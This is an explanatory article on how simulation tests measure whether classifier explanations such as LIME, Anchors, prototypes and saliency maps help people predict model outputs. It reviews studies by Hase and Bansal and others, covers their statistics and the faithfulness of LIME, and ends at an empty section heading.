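# Why algorithmic explanations gave small gains in human simulation of classifiers

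## How a simulation test works

A simulation test is an experiment in which people predict a machine-learning model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers often run these tests on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, to find out whether explanations of a classifier are useful. Several well-known programs produce these explanations automatically, for example by listing the words or highlighting the part of a photograph that most affected the output. If an explanation helps people understand a classifier, they should get better at predicting its outputs.

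In one such trial, from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a student reads 16 one-sentence extracts from film reviews. Each extract appears with its true label, positive or negative, and the output of a neural network that classifies reviews by sentiment. The network is right about 81% of the time, so some of its outputs look odd. For example, it labels "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The student then guesses the network's output for 16 or 32 new reviews without looking back at the examples. Next, the student sees the same 16 examples with explanations added and guesses again on the same new reviews. The student's simulation accuracy is the share of guesses that match the network's output. The gain is the second round's accuracy minus the first's, in percentage points.

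### Two kinds of question

The student here is doing forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed it as a way to test explanations on ordinary people, without a particular application in mind. In their version, people receive an input and an explanation and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output". They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to get a different output.

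Collecting creative edits from participants is slow, so Hase and Bansal turned the second task round. A program edits the input, and the person predicts the output for the edited version. In one item "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the right answer was that the output stayed positive. (The program swaps words for near neighbours, which is why the result reads so strangely.)

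Simulation tests treat the ability to predict a model's output as a sign of understanding it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) explains this idea using a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. People call such a model understandable because they can keep a working model of it in mind and predict its output for any input. On this view, someone understands a model's rules if they can infer them from past cases and apply them correctly to new ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of graduate school applicants who study past applications and the committee's decisions. If the committee also published good reasons for its decisions, applicants should get better at predicting them, whereas a form letter about the large number of applications would not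 help.

Simulation tests are based on an earlier, stricter idea. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model as simulatable when a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton doubted that even linear models and decision trees meet this standard once they are large enough. A simulation test only requires people to predict the model's output, by any method, so it can be used on neural networks. But people can also score well without having learned anything about the model, which causes most of the design problems described below.

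### What the reader sees

Most of the explanations in these tests are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction with a short list of features and their weights. Methods that score input features this way are called feature attribution methods. If a model predicts flu, the list might show "sneeze" and "headache" counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" counting against it. To get the weights for a text, LIME makes many copies with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. One of Hase and Bansal's reviews begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". Its LIME list had five words: look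 (0.15), best (0.10), teenagers (−0.08), they (−0.12) and cynical (−0.18). These sum to −0.13, and adding the baseline of 0.54 gives 0.41, which is below 0.5 and therefore negative. The network also predicted negative, although the true label was positive.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed Anchors partly to address LIME's shortcomings. It gives an if-then rule instead. For example, if "not" and "bad" both appear in the sentence, the output is positive. For a table of census records, a rule might be that if a person has no capital gain or loss and has never married, the output is "earns $50,000 or less". The method searches for rules that hold at least 95% of the time among similar inputs. A rule gives the reader no information about inputs that don't meet its conditions.

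A prototype explanation is a similar known case. For the "Pretty much sucks" review, readers saw another review with the line "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", along with the words that counted most towards the match, "but" and "funny". The explanation comes from the design of the classifier itself, because Hase and Bansal built a network that stores 40 reference cases for each sentiment and gives a new review the class of the nearest one.

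Decision-boundary explanations show edits that flip the output. The program tries thousands of altered versions of the input, picks one that changes the output with the fewest edits, and displays the edits step by step. For example, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" gets a positive output. Replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique" makes the output negative.

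The usual explanation for images is a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over the picture. Colin and colleagues used a classifier that separates huskies from wolves mainly by whether the background is snow or grass. For a picture with snow, a good map has its hot colours on the snow.

### Leakage, label-guessing and the baseline

Anyone who sees a LIME total of 0.41 can answer "negative" without reading the review. This is called leakage, which happens when an explanation reveals the model's output without showing how the model works. Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme form, a method that highlights the first word of a text whenever the output is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1. A reader who notices this pattern can score 100% without learning anything about how the classifier works.

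Ordinary explanations leak too. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted an explanation as leaking if a language model, standing in for the human reader, could name the output from the explanation alone. By that measure, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on a set of sentence pairs whose logical relation the model had to name. It is hard to see how a good reason for an answer could avoid hinting at the answer, and Hase, Zhang and colleagues do not regard leakage as a defect of the explanations. The problem is that readers can score well on the test by using the hint. Hase, Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two figures.

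A simpler remedy is to hide the explanations when people answer. In the film-review trial, the student studies examples with explanations, then answers on new reviews without them. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) also hide explanations during the answering phase in *ConSim*, for the same reason. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay visible because it concerns the original input, whose output the person already knows.

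Readers can also predict a model's output by guessing the true label. They bring a task prior, a belief about the right answer that has nothing to do with the model. The network is right on 81% of reviews, so someone who ignored it and judged perfectly whether each review was positive would match its output on about 26 of 32 randomly sampled reviews. That score could be mistaken for a deep understanding of the network, and an explanation could raise it by at most 19 percentage points.

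Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test items by true label and by whether the network was right. A set of 32 items has eight positive reviews the network gets right, eight it gets wrong, and the same split for negative reviews. Someone who guesses each review's true label now matches the network's output on the 16 items it gets right and misses the other 16, scoring 50%. Answering "positive" every time also scores 50%, because the network outputs "positive" on half the items.

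The arithmetic is easy to put in general form. Let c be the share of test items on which the classifier is right, a the share of those items on which the reader matches its output, and b the share of the classifier's errors that the reader matches. Then

simulation accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × b

A reader who always guesses the correct label matches all of the model's correct predictions (a = 1) and none of its errors (b = 0). Their score is therefore c, the share of items the model classified correctly, which is one half when the test is balanced between correct and incorrect predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 0.7 on balanced items requires matching at least 40% of the model's errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

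In a two-class test, a person who guesses the true label and sometimes gets it wrong will still score 50%, provided their mistakes are equally common among the items the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If people and the classifier misread the same ambiguous reviews, people will score above 50% without understanding the classifier at all. Balancing therefore removes most of the shortcut, but probably not all of it. It also makes classifier errors more common than in everyday use, so a balanced score doesn't estimate how well people would predict the classifier in practice.

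The counterfactual test also needs a safeguard, so half the edits flip the classifier's output and half leave it unchanged. Someone who always answers "no change" is therefore right only half the time.

Another loophole is letting people skip items. In the user study for Anchors, participants could choose "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues computed accuracy only over the predictions people made, because they cared whether people are right when they feel confident. But a very narrow rule can score well on this measure even though it helps with few inputs. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every item.

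Even with leakage and label-guessing under control, a raw score doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because people also learn from the examples themselves. The no-explanation baseline measures this learning by giving participants the same examples and outputs without the explanations. If participants score 68% with explanations and 65% without them, the explanations added 3 percentage points.

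Researchers disagree about how to run a simulation test. Hase and Bansal test the same person twice on the same items, first without explanations and then with them, and attribute any improvement to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that the order never varies, so people may do better in the second round because of practice. The objection is fair, because practice would inflate the gain, fatigue would shrink it, and a fixed order makes it impossible to separate either from the effect of the explanations. Colin and colleagues instead put different people in each condition, and gave one further group heatmaps that carried no information about the classifier, to check whether merely seeing a heatmap makes a difference. Because people vary, this design needs many more participants. Colin and colleagues also report a ratio, whereas Hase and Bansal report a difference, so a rise from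 60% to 66% would be a ratio of 1.1 on the first measure and a gain of 6 points on the second.

Researchers still use the two-round design. Hong and Roth adopted it from Hase and Bansal in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) to test the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Hong and Roth also applied it to counterfactual questions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

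### Where a benefit can get lost

Even when a test avoids all these traps, a gain close to zero doesn't by itself show where the problem is. Any benefit has to pass from the classifier to the explanation, then to the reader, and then to the reader's answer, and it can be lost in at least four places along the way.

The explanation may misdescribe the classifier. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drives the classifier's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. LIME's −0.18 for "cynical" is an estimate from a simple weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the original LIME paper that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it.

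A simulation test cannot prove whether an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation can be useless and an unfaithful one can help users. A complete list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful, as Colin and colleagues note, but no reader could use it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling when to trust the model, even though the heatmap reflects nothing of how the model works.

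An accurate explanation may still be irrelevant to the question. The counterfactual item built from the teenage-boys review replaces "cynical and serious" with "crass and deliberate". Removing "cynical" raises the LIME total from 0.41 to 0.59, which suggests a positive output. But the list has no weight for "crass", and the answer may well depend on that word.

In a forward test, readers must also apply what they have learned to new inputs, and how hard this is probably depends on the type of data. Every row of a census table has the same columns, so a reader who has learned that marital status counts can at least look it up in the next row. A new film review, however, consists largely of words that were not in the explained examples. Familiar words can also mislead. The Anchors paper by Ribeiro and colleagues shows a LIME explanation in which "not" counts towards a positive output because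 the sentence describes something as "not bad". A reader who applies that weight to "not good" will get the wrong answer. With photographs, readers have only patches of pixels to carry over to the next image.

The reader may also have a good explanation and not use it. Most people who read the review "Pretty much sucks" immediately form an opinion about it, and answering from that opinion is much easier than adding up weights.

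## How large the measured gains were

In 2020 Hase and Bansal ran the same simulation tests on five explanation methods. On average, explanations raised simulation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, from 67% to 70%. Only two results were statistically significant, but the experiment was small enough that it could have missed gains that would matter in practice. Two other studies, one on questions about photographs and one on shop reviews, found no benefit. The 2018 study that introduced Anchors reported much larger benefits, in large part because participants could skip questions they were unsure about.

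### Five methods and 39 tests

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal wanted this background because the explanations use conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. They tested everyone in person, paid $15 an hour, and used a screening test to check that people understood the procedure and the explanations. Two people failed it, and Hase and Bansal discarded a third person's answers because they finished too quickly. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with a different explanation method and different data, for a total of 39 tests.

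Each test paired one of five explanation methods with one of two datasets, giving ten conditions with about four tests in each. The methods were LIME, Anchors, prototypes, decision-boundary explanations and Composite, which showed the other four kinds of explanation at once. The datasets were the film reviews described above and Adult, a table of census records on 15,682 people. For the census records, a second neural network predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83% of the time.

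The tests had a forward part and a counterfactual part. The forward part followed the four phases of the film-review trial described above. In the counterfactual part, people answered the same questions about up to 32 edited inputs in two rounds. They saw the true label of each original input in both rounds, but an explanation of the classifier's output for that input only in the second. Some people had to leave early, so Hase and Bansal counted only items that a person had answered both with and without explanations. That left 2,166 responses, 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual.

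The table below gives the gain for each method on each type of data, with forward and counterfactual responses combined. Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted the network's output on about 63% of review items and 71% of census items.

| Method | Film reviews: gain | p | Responses | Census records: gain | p | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | 190 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | **.014** | 179 |
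| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | 181 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 | 215 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | 223 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 | 192 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | 230 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 | 182 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | 320 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 | 254 |

The number after ± is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. For LIME on census records, the data are compatible with a true gain of about 2 to 20 points. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one measured if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05, and only LIME on census records meets that standard here.

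A second table groups the same responses by type of test. People started at about 70% in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test.

| Method | Forward: gain | p | Responses | Counterfactual: gain | p | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | .197 | 190 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | .309 | 179 |
| Anchors | +0.86 ± 10.48 | .869 | 199 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | .140 | 197 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 | 223 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** | **.032** | 192 |
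| Decision boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | .876 | 205 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | .667 | 207 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | .618 | 286 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | .122 | 288 |

The significant result here is the 9.53-point gain for prototype explanations in the counterfactual test. In the forward test, accuracy fell slightly with prototypes, and Hase and Bansal suggest that they may help only when people can see them next to the input. These results aren't fully comparable with those for the other methods, because prototype explanations come from their own network. People in that condition were therefore predicting a different classifier, which may have been easier or harder to learn.

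Composite explanations did not clearly help, even though they contained the most information. Their gain of 3.80 points on film reviews was the largest among the five methods, but its interval was −7 to +15. On census records the gain was close to zero.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on both reviews (4.8) and census records (5.4). On census records, Composite came second with 5.1 and Prototype came last with 4.2.

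If people can tell which explanations help them, they should answer more accurately after seeing one they rate highly. In the second counterfactual round, people rated an explanation and answered a question about the same item, so their ratings can be compared with their accuracy. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On census records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. The ratings therefore did not predict accuracy, but these ranges do not rule out a link, and 5 points per step would be a lot on a seven-point scale. Until someone shows such a link, ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's accuracy.

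### Small gains or poor measurement

Most of the intervals in these tables are wider than the gains, so a non-significant result is weak evidence about whether a method works. We can calculate how large a gain would have to be for the experiment to detect it reliably.

Take LIME on census records, where the half-width is 8.83 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is about 4.5 points, and an estimate is significant only if it is larger than about 8.8. If the true gain were exactly 8.8, random variation would put the estimate below that line half the time. Researchers planning an experiment usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and for that the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

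smallest reliably detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × half-width ÷ 1.96 ≈ 1.43 × half-width

For the ten conditions in the first table, this gives values from 12.3 points (Anchors on census records) to 18.9 points (decision-boundary explanations on reviews). None of the ten estimated gains is that large. If a method truly added 5 points, a useful improvement, the experiment would have had only an 11% to 21% chance of detecting it.

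Detecting a 5-point gain reliably would have taken far more data. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so getting from 12.3 down to 5 takes (12.3 ÷ 5)², or about 6 times as much, and getting from 18.9 down to 5 takes about 14 times as much. Hase and Bansal would have needed between about 230 and 560 tests instead of 39. Adding participants alone might not have been enough, because everyone working with the same type of data saw the same items. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it also means that each new participant adds less information. A larger experiment would probably need more reviews and records too.

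The intervals may even be too narrow. Hase and Bansal calculated them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples people and items from the data to see how much the result varies. With only about four people per condition, this method tends to understate how much people in general differ.

Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they find. In the first table, an estimate had to be at least 8.6 points to be significant, so a method with a true gain of 5 points could reach significance only if chance raised its estimate by at least 3.6 points. LIME probably does help with census records, but its true gain is more likely below 11 points than above.

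Even if none of the methods had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and rather strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests in each table, the threshold becomes .005, and neither .014 nor .032 meets it. The two gains may still be real, but they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Hase and Bansal themselves advise caution because the intervals are wide.

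The experiment estimates the average gain more precisely than the gain from any single method. The ten gains in the first table average 3.2 points. If the ten conditions were independent, the 95% interval for that average would run from about 0 to 6.4 points. But they share items and some participants, so the real interval is probably somewhat wider. Even so, an average gain of 10 points or more looks unlikely. The average gain was 0.2 points for forward simulation and 6.1 for counterfactual simulation, where the explanation stays on the screen. Each of these two averages is uncertain by more than 4 points, so the difference could be chance.

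Colin and colleagues object that everyone answered without explanations first, so some of the gain could come from practice. This is one of two flaws they see in the design, and more data would fix neither. If they are right about practice, the true gains are even smaller than the measured ones. But the average gain in the forward test was only 0.2 points, so any practice effect there was probably small, unless fatigue or unhelpful explanations cancelled it out. Practice could matter more in the counterfactual test, where people saw the same inputs and edits twice.

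Colin and colleagues also object that participants saw the true labels along with the network's outputs. They argue that the labels serve no purpose and can bias people, and they left them out of their own experiments. Someone who sees the right answer next to each output may well start thinking about what the right answer should be, which a simulation test is meant to prevent. But the labels also show people where the network goes wrong, and half of the test items were errors. Participants saw the labels both with and without explanations, so the labels can't produce a gain by themselves, though they could make it easier or harder for an explanation to help.

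Hase and Bansal also checked for regression to the mean, another source of false gains. A group that happens to do badly in the first round tends to do better in the second, even without explanations. The largest gains came from groups whose first-round accuracy was above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it, so an unlucky start doesn't explain the main results. The check can't detect gains from practice, which would raise scores in every group.

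### Photographs and shop reviews

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) shows how much people can learn from a model's outputs alone. The study used a visual question answering model, which takes a photograph and a question such as "What color is the umbrella?" and chooses one of 1,000 possible answers. The 280 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw a single question with 100 different photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

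Many of the photographs in the exact-answer task had nothing to do with the question, so common sense was little help in predicting the model's answers. When asked the colour of grass in a picture without any, for example, the model tended to name the most prominent colour in the scene. People who practised without feedback predicted the model's exact answer 21% of the time. Those who saw the model's answer after each practice guess reached 51% on new photographs, a gain of 30 points. Always giving the model's most common answer to each question would score 31%, so they had learned more than which answers were common. When people predicted whether the model would be correct, feedback raised their accuracy by 13 points, from 63% to 76%.

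Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden; highlights on the words and image regions the model had weighted most; and a saliency map made with the Grad-CAM method. None significantly improved either kind of prediction beyond what feedback had achieved. They also made no significant difference to people who got no feedback, or who got feedback but saw the explanations only during practice.

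These results don't rule out a gain or loss of a few points from the explanations. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, had only 14 people in each condition, two for each of seven questions. People who saw explanations did slightly worse at predicting the exact answer. The 2018 paper gives the scores with explanations only as a chart and cites overlapping confidence intervals as evidence of no difference, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is significant. Still, the same kind of experiment easily detected the benefit of feedback, so any benefit from these explanations must have been much smaller.

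At least one of the explanations contained little useful information. A simple rule that predicted "correct" whenever the model's confidence in its top answer passed a certain level was right 60% of the time. People with no help were right slightly more often.

The feedback result also shows why the no-explanation baseline matters. If a researcher had compared people who knew nothing about the model with people who had seen 50 of its answers along with explanations, the explanations would have seemed to add 30 points to the accuracy of exact predictions. Nearly all of that improvement came from seeing the answers.

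In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas later used Hase and Bansal's forward test with many more people, 241 students and staff at their university. Their classifier decides whether an Amazon review is about a given product, in this case chocolate bars, or is an anomaly that belongs to something else, such as a gaming mouse or a Bluetooth speaker. Participants had 20 reviews to study and predicted the classifier's output for 10 new ones, the same 10 in both rounds.

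Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a list of words in the review that were typical of chocolate-bar reviews, or a statement that there were none. The second listed the five most influential words according to SHAP, a feature attribution method based on game theory. The third was a short justification of the output written by the language model GPT-3.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
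|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical words | 78 | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 ± 2.8 |
| SHAP | 89 | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-3 | 77 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 ± 3.2 |

The half-widths here are calculated from each group's size and the spread of individual gains reported by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues. (The group sizes add up to 244, three more than the stated total.) They are about a third the size of those for Hase and Bansal, and all three intervals exclude a gain of 5 points. The typical-words explanations may have done some harm, but that result is borderline after allowing for three comparisons. The main weakness is that everyone answered the same ten questions. The intervals therefore account for differences between people but not between reviews, and ten other reviews might have given a different result.

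Only the SHAP explanations came from analysing the classifier. The lists of typical words came from counting words in the reviews it had accepted. GPT-3 was given the review and the classifier's output but had no access to the classifier itself, so it could only guess at a plausible reason. The study is good evidence that these explanations didn't help, but only the SHAP results are a test of whether information about the classifier helps.

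Participants' accuracy was 70% to 76% before they saw any explanations. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues think this is because people can classify the reviews themselves, since they can see that a review is about chocolate without knowing anything about the model. The researchers balanced the reviews between normal and anomalous but do not mention balancing them by whether the classifier was right. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of how many anomalies it finds and how many of its alarms are correct) was about 92%. With so few errors to predict, guessing the true label would have been a good strategy, and knowing the classifier's quirks would have helped little. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues repeatedly told participants to predict the model's output, but suspect that some kept using their own judgement.

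People still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so high starting accuracy can't fully explain the lack of improvement. Some reviews were ambiguous, which may have made the classifier's output hard to predict with or without an explanation.

Practice from repeating the questions doesn't guarantee a higher score. These participants always answered without explanations first, as in the 2020 experiment, but their accuracy stayed flat or fell when they answered again with explanations.

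The participants' preferences were again a poor guide to accuracy. They ranked typical words as the most useful of the three kinds of explanation, with an average rank of 1.6, although accuracy dropped most with them. GPT-3 explanations had an average rank of 1.7 and SHAP 2.1.

Colin and colleagues, with about 30 people in each condition, measured a larger gain of 21 points for one kind of saliency map on the husky and wolf photographs, but no significant gain on a harder set of animal pictures. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of user studies that found explanations had inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and the performance of people working with AI.

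Two papers from 2026 report more positive results, under different conditions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) gives people's accuracy at predicting a mushroom classifier's outputs, broken down by their reasoning strategy. Among people who checked one attribute after another against a threshold, accuracy was 74.6% with an explanation on the screen and 63.2% without one. The standard errors are about 1 point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the explanation was visible during a forward test, so leakage may account for some of the 11-point gain.

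In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth found that people predicted a language model's answers to edited questions more accurately after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. The size of the gain depended strongly on how Hong and Roth had edited the question. These explanations are ordinary sentences about facts and reasons, unlike LIME weights or saliency maps, so the result doesn't show whether those methods would do better today than they did in 2020.

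### Why the Anchors study reported larger benefits

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student used LIME for one data set and Anchors for the other. The data sets were Adult and records on released prisoners, where the classifier predicted whether each person would be arrested again. The students looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the output for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two.

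After a single Anchors rule, the share of correct predictions rose from 54.8% to 100% on Adult and from 83.1% to 97.8% on the prisoner records. But these percentages exclude every "I don't know" answer, and the researchers had told students to make a prediction only when they were very confident.

With one Anchors rule, students answered 43% of the Adult cases and 25% of the prisoner cases. If half of the 26 students saw Anchors on each data set, the near-perfect scores are based on about 56 answers for Adult and 32 for the prisoner records. Students correctly predicted 44% of all Adult cases without explanations and 43% with one rule. They made almost no wrong predictions with the rule, mostly because they made fewer predictions.

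The table below shows estimated scores for students if they had been required to answer every case, which allows comparison with the other studies. Skipped cases are counted as random guesses, half of them correct. A student who answered 43.1% of cases, all correctly, would then score 43.1 + 56.9 ÷ 2, or about 72%.

| Explanations seen | Adult: answered | Right when answered | Estimated accuracy on all cases | Prisoners: answered | Right when answered | Estimated accuracy on all cases |
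|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 54% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 71% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 66% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 77% |
| One Anchors | 43.1% | 100.0% | 72% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 62% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 81% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 64% |
| Two Anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 73% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 71% |

On this estimate, one Anchors rule helps on Adult and hurts on the prisoner records. Averaged over both data sets, the gain from Anchors is about 4 points after one rule and 10 after two. For LIME it is about 9 points after one explanation and 10 after two, so the clear advantage of Anchors disappears. It is pessimistic to assume that students would have guessed randomly on the cases they skipped, because they might have had some idea of the answers. The figures also vary considerably from row to row, as expected with about 13 students answering ten questions each.

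Students with an Anchors rule evidently recognised when it didn't apply, which matters to Ribeiro and colleagues. This may be more useful than a higher score on every case for someone who can refer doubtful cases to a colleague, but it differs from the gain that Hase and Bansal measured. The students were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the Adult dataset with one rule, compared with 30 seconds without explanations.

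The choice of test cases may also have inflated the benefits. Ribeiro and colleagues drew the cases at random, so the classifier's correct outputs probably outnumbered its errors. The Adult rule quoted earlier, about people who have never married and have no capital gains or losses, describes the classifier but also helps predict who really has a low income. A student who took it as a fact about incomes would match the classifier more often on random cases. On a test set with equal numbers of correct outputs and errors, the same student would gain about as many matches on the correct outputs as they lost on the errors. The published figures don't show how much of the benefit came from this.

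## Explanations that misdescribe the classifier

An explanation may fail to help because it is wrong. Suppose a list of weights gives the word "bad" a weight of zero, although the classifier depends heavily on that word. Someone who studies the list will learn the wrong rule, and the more they rely on it, the more of the classifier's outputs they will mispredict. If most explanations in the older studies were this unfaithful, that alone could account for the small gains.

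Mathematical work shows how LIME can misdescribe a classifier, and a 2026 experiment measured how much inaccurate explanations hurt readers' performance. But researchers have no agreed way to score how faithfully explanations describe real classifiers, so it is hard to know how much inaccurate explanations contributed to the small gains in the older studies.

### How LIME can go wrong

LIME fits its weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on thousands of copies of a text with random words missing. For each copy it picks at random how many words to remove, and then which ones. The best weights are those that make this total as small as possible:

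error = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)]²

The total runs over all the copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the classifier's probability of, say, "positive", and z₁ is 1 if the first word is still there and 0 if it is missing. The w's are the weights that LIME is looking for, with w₀ as the baseline. The factor π(z) makes copies closer to the original count more. Finally, LIME shows only the few most important words, five in Hase and Bansal's experiment. (The original version picks these words first and then fits their weights.)

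The formula has no term for two words acting together. In an invented example that shows why this matters, only "not" and "bad" affect a classifier's output for a sentence. The table shows the classifier's probability of "positive" for each kind of copy. The last column gives the best weighted sum when all four copies count equally.

| Words left in the copy | Classifier | LIME's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
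| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "not" only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The weighted sum starts at 0.3 and adds 0.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The word "bad" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 next to "not" and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on its own, and these effects cancel out to give it a weight of zero. LIME would therefore leave "bad" off the list, and a reader would conclude that the classifier ignores the word. The reader would then mispredict the classifier's output on reviews that contain "bad" without "not".

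The sum is off by 0.2 on every copy, so the problem is detectable. Ribeiro and colleagues noted in the original LIME paper that the program could use the copies to estimate its own faithfulness and show the user the estimate. Hase and Bansal did not show their participants such an estimate.

Changing how much the distant copies count changes the weights. If LIME used only the original sentence and the two copies with one word missing, "bad" would get a weight of +0.4. That is correct for this sentence, where deleting "bad" lowers the probability by 0.4, but as a guide to the word in general it is even more misleading than a weight of zero. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows the same effect with a real neural network. For the sentence "This is not bad.", LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because only the combination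 made the output positive.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found a review in which the weight of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as they increased the influence of copies with more words deleted. They know of no principled way to choose this setting. They also derived the weights LIME gives for a classifier that outputs 1 only if certain words are all present. If two words are required, the text is long and all copies count equally, each of the two words gets a weight of about 0.5. A classifier that adds 0.5 for each word would get the same two weights. But deleting one of the words lowers the first classifier's output from 1 to 0, and the second's only to 0.5.

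Mardaoui and Garreau see their results as favorable to LIME because it gives large weights to the words the classifier uses and weights near zero to the others. In these simple cases LIME does find the right words, and the reader misses only how they work together.

Results for tables are similar. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that LIME describes linear functions well and ignores columns that the function doesn't use. They also found that it produces artifacts that can mislead when a model divides the data into regions, as decision trees do. In *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), they showed that poor settings can make LIME miss important features. With images, LIME greys out patches of the picture, so it can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an example from the original LIME paper. *Beyond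 Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a newer variant, HF-LIME, reproduced classifiers' outputs near the input with less error than LIME did in tests on medical and wine data.

It is harder to say how often any of this misled people in a simulation test. Hase and Bansal describe one item on which people got only 7 of 13 answers right after seeing explanations from the various methods. The item starts from the "bittersweet film" review quoted earlier, which the network labelled positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the output to negative. LIME's five weights for the original were all smaller than 0.04, with a baseline of 0.91. Without the three replaced words, the total would still be above 0.8, so a reader would expect the output to stay positive.

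Hase and Bansal concluded that LIME had missed the words the output depended on. That may be true, but the edit also added "devoid", and LIME only weights words in the original input. We can't tell from a failed item like this whether the explanation was unfaithful or just irrelevant to the question. Measuring how much unfaithfulness reduces people's accuracy in predicting the classifier's output requires an experiment that controls how faithful the explanations are.

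### What inaccurate heatmaps cost readers

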